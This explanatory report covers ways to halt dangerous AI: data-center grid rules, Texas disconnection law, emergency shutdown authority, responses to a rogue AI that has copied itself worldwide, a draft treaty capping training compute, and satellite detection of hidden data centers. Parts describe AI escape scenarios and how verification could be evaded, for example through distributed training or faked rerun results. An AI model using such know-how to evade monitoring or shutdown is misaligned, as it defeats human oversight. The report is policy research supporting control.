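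Binding rules for data centers are on the way. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on July 16, gave NERC until the end of the year to submit standards. The drafts that NERC (2026) put out for comment cover connecting the sites, exchanging operational data with them, and coordinating their protective equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts passed a final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100,000 volts or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

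National rules to keep data centers from disconnecting from the grid too readily will take longer. NERC's first set of standards omits them, and PJM expects national rules in 2027. PJM's own proposal would require data centers of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. It would take effect on January 16, 2027, and give existing sites a year to comply. A similar rule has been in force in Texas since August 1, 2026, according to POWER Magazine.

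Fifty megawatts can power roughly 50,000 H100 chips. By common estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of the older A100s, which would need well under half that power. The 50-megawatt threshold makes sense for protecting a grid, but it would miss some sites that matter to an AI regulator.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has a law that lets outsiders disconnect a large data center without its owner's consent. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025, four years after a winter storm forced the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to order power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. Millions of homes lost electricity in freezing weather. So many data centers have since asked to connect to the grid that legislators wanted them to lose power before households in the next emergency.

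The law's main provisions apply to customers of 75 megawatts or more. If such a customer connects to the transmission grid after December 31, 2025, its utility must have a way to cut it off during "firm load shed," when ERCOT orders outages because it has no other way left to balance the grid. Any necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. ERCOT declares the emergency and gives the order, and the local utility carries it out, coordinating with the customer if feasible. Certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt.

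ERCOT can also act before that stage, once it has used nearly all the reserves available on the market. After reasonable notice, it can have the utility tell large customers with backup generators to run them or use less power. The law also creates a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large customers to cut demand when it expects an emergency and can give them at least 24 hours' notice.

These powers are meant to free electricity for other customers, so a data center can meet ERCOT's needs by switching to its own generators and can keep computing. A site with enough diesel could run through the whole emergency. A campus that also had its own gas plant could continue for much longer at reduced capacity. At Abilene, for example, 360 megawatts of gas generation would cover about a third of the site's estimated demand.

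Even so, the law does several things that an AI shutdown law would have to do. It specifies who gives the order and who operates the switch, and it makes the switch a condition of getting a connection. The utility can also restore power once the emergency ends, so disconnection could serve as a bargaining tool. To use the law to stop dangerous AI, legislators would have to extend it to on-site generators and to sites connected before 2026. They would also have to name someone competent to judge an AI emergency, since ERCOT's expertise is in electricity. Even then, the law would not apply to the 84 large sites in Epoch AI's data that are outside Texas.

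### Towns that refuse data centers

Local governments can often block a data center before it is built, because developers usually need zoning approval. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells. Other cities and counties have since adopted their own moratoriums. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion in American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Most of that total was for delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

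On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

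A town has the most leverage over a data center before construction. It can refuse a permit or demand money, quieter equipment or a limit on water use, but once the data center is built, the town has few ways to stop the work inside. Refusing a permit also does not necessarily reduce the amount of AI computing in the world. After Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019, developers built many of them across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor.

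If enough American towns refuse data centers, developers will probably concentrate in the places that still welcome them, build private power plants far from cities, or go abroad. Concentration in a few counties would make AI sites easier to watch. Private power plants would put more of them outside grid operators' control, and foreign sites would expose customers to the kinds of risks that Amazon's customers faced in the Gulf.

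### Who could order an emergency shutdown

The developer can act fastest. Its staff can stop a model with a software command, and a cloud company can close a customer's account, both without cutting the power. Outsiders would need to cut the electricity only if the developer and the cloud company refused, could not be reached, or had lost control of their systems.

No American law clearly allows an official to switch off a data center because of what an AI model is doing there. The Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary emergency authority over the generation and delivery of electricity. During a winter storm in January 2026, Secretary Chris Wright used it to let ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, call on backup generators at data centers. That order was meant to keep homes supplied, and a court might not let the secretary use the same authority to shut down a computer program. A president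 could try to use broader emergency powers, but the government would almost certainly contact the company first.

Cutting off grid power is quick, but backup systems can then keep a data center running. The utility equipment in Virginia isolated each fault in less than a tenth of a second. Batteries can then power a site for minutes and generators for days, unless someone on site prevents the generators from starting. Deciding to act could take longer than any of these steps except waiting for the fuel to run out. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the California research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. They were told that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. The designers chose that delay, so it doesn't predict how long a real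 government would take to find out. But a key finding was that participants needed to know who was behind the attack, and a real government would also need to work that out before it knew which building to shut down.

The harm to others depends on how precisely the authorities can target the cutoff. If a campus only trains models, few people outside the company would notice if it stopped. If it also runs a public cloud, banks and hospitals could lose services, as Yandex's customers did. Cutting power to a whole region would do the most harm, and it wouldn't stop the data centers at first, because they would switch to generators while homes went dark. When Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their grid power on April 28, 2025, large data centers there kept running on generators.

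An order to switch off many data centers at once would also require some warning. If all 10 gigawatts of PJM's large computing sites disconnected at the same time, the sudden drop in demand would be more than two and a half times as large as the one in July 2026. Grid operators could probably manage the same drop over an hour or two by reducing power plant output to match.

### When the model is running somewhere else

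A finished model needs very little of the campus that trained it. Suppose that a two-terabyte model, the size that a trillion weights take up, runs on Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory apiece. Two servers with eight chips each would have:

16 × 141 gigabytes ≈ 2.3 terabytes

That is enough to hold the model with a little working space. The two servers would draw around 20 kilowatts, less than 1/50,000 of the power Colossus 2 uses for computing. If someone had copied the weights to another data center before the shutdown, the model could be running again as soon as those servers loaded it.

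Several copies make the task much harder. If a model runs at 20 sites and each shutdown order has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping every copy is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

Commercial models often run at many sites, but a cooperative owner can stop all the copies from one place. The danger arises when nobody has a complete list of the copies because the model was stolen, was released openly or escaped.

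The difference between a contained model and one that has spread is central to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. They listed 35 measures, from tracking chip shipments to limiting the release of model weights, rated how ready the technology for each one is, and judged which measures five plans for a halt would need.

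Fifteen measures got the highest rating, including inspecting data centers and monitoring or restricting computing there. Eight got the lowest, among them chips that report their own location and limits on consumer hardware. The ratings are preliminary judgments, not the results of tests, and a high one means only that no technical obstacle remains. A government could still lack the legal power or the will. Most of the five plans depend on at least some measures with the lowest rating. (Several involve verifying that facilities stay switched off under an international agreement, which takes longer preparation than an emergency shutdown.)

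Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems in an emergency if they exist only in data centers. They are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that has spread to personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest researching measures such as switching off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and widespread cyberattacks. They also propose making it harder for a rogue AI to spread, for example by having cloud and financial companies check who their customers are.

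Some of those last resorts look worse on closer inspection. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has copied itself around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer chose three responses that might work globally and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself, then examined the conditions each would need to succeed.

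The first was to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses would disable electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, and a large data center might protect its servers better than a house protects a phone. The explosions could also wreck the power grids that people would need in order to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

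The second option was to shut down the internet, which would contain the AI but not remove it. The US government would need control of most of the large network operators, many of which are foreign. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of its 12 main operators are American, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible, because it has more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of subsea cables and many private links.

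The third option was to use other AI programs against the rogue one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two, but such programs are speculative and could themselves escape control.

Vermeer left out cutting power to particular data centers because the paper was about global measures, but noted that authorities might prefer to cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region if they knew which sites to target. That is compatible with the view of Barnett and colleagues, and both papers make prevention the priority. Neither tested how long a real shutdown would take at a site with several days of fuel.

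Preparation would make local shutdowns much more practical. Vermeer argues that countries could coordinate rapid local and national action if they planned it before the crisis. At each large site, the authorities would need to know who can stop the generators as well as the grid supply, which other services share the building, and where else the owner keeps copies of the model. NERC's alert and the Texas law have begun to provide some of this information for grid emergencies, but neither covers where the copies are.

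## A proposed treaty that would halt large training runs

An emergency shutdown may come too late if copies of a dangerous model have already spread, so some researchers want governments to prevent anyone from training one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a 15-article treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe that building it with today's methods would risk human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress toward it until researchers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

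### The limits on training

The draft treaty would ban any training run larger than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, after the developer disclosed its code, data and planned amount of computation. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, and a new international technical body could pause a run that showed worrying results. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

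People could keep using existing models, but developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train any of them further. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

Many existing models exceed these limits. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and GPT-4 took about 20 times. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods get more out of the same computation every year. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below what countries already had and made them scrap warships.

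Inspectors can't see a training run from outside a building, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the treaty. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could tighten a limit at once in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

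### Three rival sets of limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compare these figures with three other proposals from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last two also limit processing speed, and the table converts those limits into H100 equivalents.

| Proposal | Training banned above | License or monitoring above | Speed banned above | License or monitoring of speed above |
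|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | No limit | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

A developer that repeated GPT-4's training run would break the rules in the first two proposals but would only need a license in the others. The strictest and loosest bans are a thousandfold apart, though better training methods could make up that difference fairly quickly. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce what now takes 10²⁷ FLOP after:

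ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years

Estimates of the yearly improvement go as high as sixtyfold, according to Barnett, and at that rate it would take less than two years.

The speed limits also make the looser proposals stricter than they look. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 could reach that total in about three weeks, but neither Miotti nor Aguirre would let its owner use all its chips together.

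### Declaring old chips and tracking new ones

Verification would begin with a register. Within 120 days, each country would have to tell the technical body where its covered clusters are, what chips they contain and how the chips are linked. Each country would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

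Governments could check these declarations against the sales records of chip companies and server makers. These records are useful because a few companies design most AI chips and five American companies own most of the capacity, but they are much less useful for finding smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A large enough hidden stock of old chips could support a banned run, no matter how many newer chips inspectors could see elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring the largest sites on the first day, but to need up to two years to find all the smallest covered clusters.

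New chips should be easier to track than existing ones. Inspectors would follow each chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. They would start with the three makers of high-bandwidth memory and the few fabs that make advanced processors. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories. Chips are smaller than missiles and harder to tell apart from the outside, but an AI chip's large memory and specialized circuits distinguish it from a phone chip. No government yet tracks every AI chip this way, and export licenses and remote location checks cover only part of the supply.

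The draft controls chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but a sale of machines would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. Chips are useful for a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built fabs and then withdrew could keep making its own for much longer.

Tracking chips from the fab depends on Taiwan, whose government most international bodies exclude. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. Copying this arrangement would solve the legal problem better than the political one, because the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing.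 Taiwan would be disclosing details of its most valuable industry to a government that threatens to take the island by force.

### Inspecting sites

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites, aided by tamper-proof cameras. This step needs the least new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centers can often substitute for technical tools that don't work yet. Such access is practical only while most AI chips are in a manageable number of places, so the technical body could order a country to consolidate its chips further.

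A country that suspected a violation could ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China, the treaty's two most important members, could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, so no single member can block one. A refusal under the draft would look suspicious, and each side would still have its own intelligence agencies.

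### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector can't tell by looking at servers whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could distinguish the two. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so one could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the work it has done | Prototypes that attackers could probably defeat |
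| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Proposed; suitable devices still needed |
| Sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Proposed; technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on one another's projects | In use |

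Chip security features offer the clearest view, because they record the code and data directly. The UK AI Security Institute has used an early version in a pilot with Anthropic to test models confidentially. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Because Nvidia dominates the market, it could put a secure design into most new AI chips, but a flaw in that design would affect most of them too.

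Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors could add them to existing chips, and both sides could examine the devices for hidden functions. Inspectors would combine the sensors with reruns of the declared work. An inspector could pick one of the partly trained versions that the developer had saved, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check that the result roughly matches the next saved version. If 5 percent of the stretches were false and the inspector repeated 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be:

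1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Researchers have found ways to fake such results, so inspectors would need further tests. Reruns also cannot detect work that the developer never declared. The power meters are meant to catch that by showing whether the chips did more work than the developer declared.

A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training with 2025 algorithms needs far more communication between chips than inference does, so a slow network would allow only inference. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken this check.

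The three layers that depend on people, which are whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage, are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could weaken all three at once by staffing a secret project with a few loyal people, so their chances of exposing it are not independent. If they were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, together they would expose the project 87.5 percent of the time. The technical layers would help most against a project staffed this way, but they are the least developed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features in chips would take two to five years to develop, and in August 2026 Barnett still said monitoring technology needed to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

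### Switching chips off and halting production

If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than confirming what it computes. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every other check fails, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. A shutdown is more realistic under a treaty than in an emergency, because inspectors would already be on site and could watch the generators as well as the grid connection. But the site would earn nothing while it was off. If monitoring tools stayed as weak as they are now, the treaty could require owners who had done nothing wrong to switch off many data centers.

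The draft would also halt production of new AI chips wherever inspectors could not track them, until tracking became possible. If tracking failed everywhere, governments could ban new AI chips. A ban is feasible because so few fabs and packaging plants would have to comply, and they could keep making phone chips.

Such a ban is a last resort for several reasons. It would do little against a project that already had enough chips, and it would end the supply for permitted uses, such as running existing models. Most of the direct cost would fall on companies in Taiwan and South Korea, while the United States and China would control the treaty. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs, including those of Huawei's suppliers in China, to make sure they were making only other kinds of chips.

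### How governments could lose the option

The proposed halt depends on frontier AI still requiring many chips that come from few places. Barnett examines 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett helped to draft the treaty, so this account of its weaknesses comes from a supporter.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
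| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |
| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new production; training across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new ways of building AI; development of a dangerous model; its release; release of AI that can survive by itself |

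Most of the reversible developments depend on decisions that leaders could change. The ones Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Hardware is in between. But the ratings don't measure likelihood. Barnett rates the refusal of inspections as reversible, but expects today's world leaders to refuse them.

Most AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centers, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' chip purchases and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. This would keep chips where inspectors could find them. It would also make more countries depend on foreign data centers and the cables that lead to them, which many governments want to avoid.

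Sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so 24 such groups at separate sites could do it together in about a month if splitting the work did not slow it down. The chips would cost roughly $12 million at 2025 prices. The draft treaty forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but someone would have to notice that the sites were working together.

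The limit of 16 H100s therefore covers memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes for each weight, so each group could hold a model of at most:

1,280 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 16 bytes per weight = 80 billion weights

That is much smaller than a trillion-weight model, but developers could get around the limit by splitting one model's training among several groups of chips. If each group kept a complete copy of the model and they combined their results every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, each would send only about a quarter of a gigabit per second on average, assuming ten-second steps and two bytes per weight. The draft automatically treats linked chips as one cluster only above 25 gigabits per second. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled developer might disguise it. AI companies and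 smaller organizations continue to publish better methods for this kind of training.

If more efficient algorithms cut the computation needed to train a dangerous model threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored has to shrink just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half years. At the highest estimate, a sixtyfold improvement per year, the limit would reach one chip in about eight months. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and morally undesirable.

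For this reason the draft also restricts research. Countries would have to stop or supervise work on more efficient training, distributed training and better AI chips. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. The interviews would also become much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

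The draft treaty works by preventing training, so it offers little protection once a dangerous model exists. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so one would fit in the memory of an unmonitored group of 16 H100s. A developer also could not prove that it had deleted such a model, because training normally creates many copies on different chips and nobody has a reliable way to show that none survive.

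The draft permits unlimited use of existing models because, as of August 2025, they did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved greatly since then, and companies are racing to automate AI research. If an existing model can already do much of that research, governments would have to monitor inference too, which would be far more intrusive. Barnett warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and recommends acting early.

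### Objections and replies

Members would give up a good deal of sovereignty under the treaty. Foreign inspectors would work inside private and government data centers. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could use sabotage or military force as a last resort against anyone who seemed to be building superintelligence, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. The nuclear treaties are a good precedent for inspections but a weak one for the exit rules. Either side could withdraw from the 1987 missile treaty without surrendering its missile factories, and the United States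 did withdraw in 2019. Countries that never joined the proposed treaty would also not have consented to the use of sabotage or military force against them.

Military data centers would be even harder to monitor, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may have far more than 16 H100s and good reasons to keep rivals out. The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks. Barnett adds that satellite images, power connections and purchase records could partly replace inspections. But automated checks currently work less well than any other part of the system, so verification would be weakest at the sites where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

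People would also give up whatever benefits more capable models would have brought. Scher and colleagues admit this, but answer that existing models and specialized research could continue, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that researchers can reduce it without a halt, could reasonably think the treaty gives up too much. How much people would give up also depends on when the halt begins. A later halt would leave them with better models, but with more chance that one of them was already dangerous.

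Another objection is that the United States and China could change the treaty without a vote by its other members, and that governments could misuse lists of AI researchers and control over data centers. The treaty's drafters reply that the present course is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence and leave control of it to between one and ten people. They also propose narrow legal powers and more transparency. Baker and colleagues suggest checking only very large amounts of computing and using technology that lets inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Their limit of thousands of chips would intrude on far fewer people than the draft's limit of 16 chips. The comparison with a company is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. Even then, it leaves open how smaller countries would restrain the two that run the treaty.

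The most immediate objection is that neither great power has shown any sign of agreeing. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. Baker and colleagues think a terrorist attack using AI or a near miss could change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons. But a crisis could also persuade each side to build faster.

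The authors therefore also describe a gradual route. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and limited exchanges of information. They would then tell each other where their data centers are, give notice of major training runs, and test inspection methods before accepting any limits. So far they have taken only a small step in this direction. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but created no way to check compliance.

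## How well hidden data centers can be found

A treaty that limits AI training relies on a list of data centers, and a government that planned to break the treaty would leave its secret site off the list. Other countries would then have to find the site from outside. Most public evidence on how well they could do this comes from researchers who look for data centers that companies build openly.

### How much AI hardware researchers have located

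In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites. These had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI put at around 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten repeat the 15 percent but apply it to a later total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of those, or 26 percent, by the end of March 2026.

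The share had barely changed by July. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the database then covered just over 60 sites and about 27 percent of the world's capacity. By mid-September the share had risen to 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI, and by early December it was an estimated 46 percent across 99 sites. Epoch AI was expanding its research when the share jumped after July, so many of the added sites had probably never been hidden.

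The world total is rising quickly too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has kept growing at a similar rate, it rose from 20.2 million in March to nearly 40 million by December.

### Why an untraced chip is not necessarily hidden

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents (78 percent) to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten split the other 4.5 million between Chinese buyers (1.12 million) and "other" owners (3.36 million). The number of physical chips is smaller because one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

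Most of these chips are untraced for ordinary reasons. "Other" is what remains after Epoch AI has estimated the holdings of the largest cloud companies, the frontier developers and China, so it could include a cluster that a university announced in a press release. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that the Chinese chips have no named owners because Epoch AI left that breakdown for later. Some chips aren't running yet. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker delivers it, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more.

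A chip with a known owner can also be hidden. Epoch AI's total for China leaves out smuggled chips, so a chip smuggled there may still be counted as belonging to the company that first bought it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very rough because a million chips is only 5 percent of the total, and most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A small error in the total could therefore create a false gap of a million chips or hide a real one. A single cluster of that size would need about a gigawatt of power, so any hidden chips are more likely to be in many smaller clusters.

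### What satellites see

A data center has to get rid of its heat, and the equipment for doing so usually stands on the roof or beside the building. From above, the cooling units look like rectangles with fans on top. Epoch AI measures the fans, estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and calculates:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less exact, but Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

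Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

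Other signs are the backup generators, the substation and its power lines. Construction gives the earliest warning, because even free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite show freshly cleared land. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. That gave anyone watching about 20 months' notice. The analysts could tell the building was running because its spinning cooling fans left colored smears in the image. A later image showed water vapor above the towers.

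The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking future AI agreements. These images are useful because they don't depend on what companies choose to publish, but Epoch AI's searches usually begin with published information. Its analysts found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times had reported on them, by looking for cleared land in the county and comparing the new buildings with Amazon's in Indiana. A secret project would be unlikely to provide such a lead, so inspectors would also need a way to search without one.

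### Clymer's test of automatic detection

In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger sites in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If a program finds all *n* sites in a test, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

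1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 26 percent for 10 sites and 3 percent for 100. The result for small sites is also uncertain because it is based on only four cases. Since the sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a country had a million large buildings and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings. Satellites therefore work best as a first filter, and other evidence then has to confirm the flagged sites.

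Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure depends on this single analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may already do better. But deliberate concealment weakens every method of detection, and they conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

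### From 100,000 chips down to 100

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts and normally shows all the signs that Epoch AI looks for. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site this large difficult to hide. Smaller sites are often missing from Epoch AI's list, largely because they attract less attention and Epoch AI has concentrated on the biggest ones.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. It still stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building that size. Operators normally install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

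Electricity use alone may not identify a hidden data center. Its demand stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A utility would notice a constant 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and thought this was probably an undercount. Utility records would help a government search its own country much more than they would help a foreign inspector, who would depend on the utility to hand them over.

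Data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about one megawatt, tend to use air-cooled chillers rather than cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or the ground, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. Between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centers are at least this large, so even a complete list of them would not narrow the search much.

A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container and needs only ordinary air conditioning, the kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. It has no distinguishing features on the outside. Sixteen H100s, the most that the strictest treaty proposal would leave unmonitored, draw about as much power as six electric ovens.

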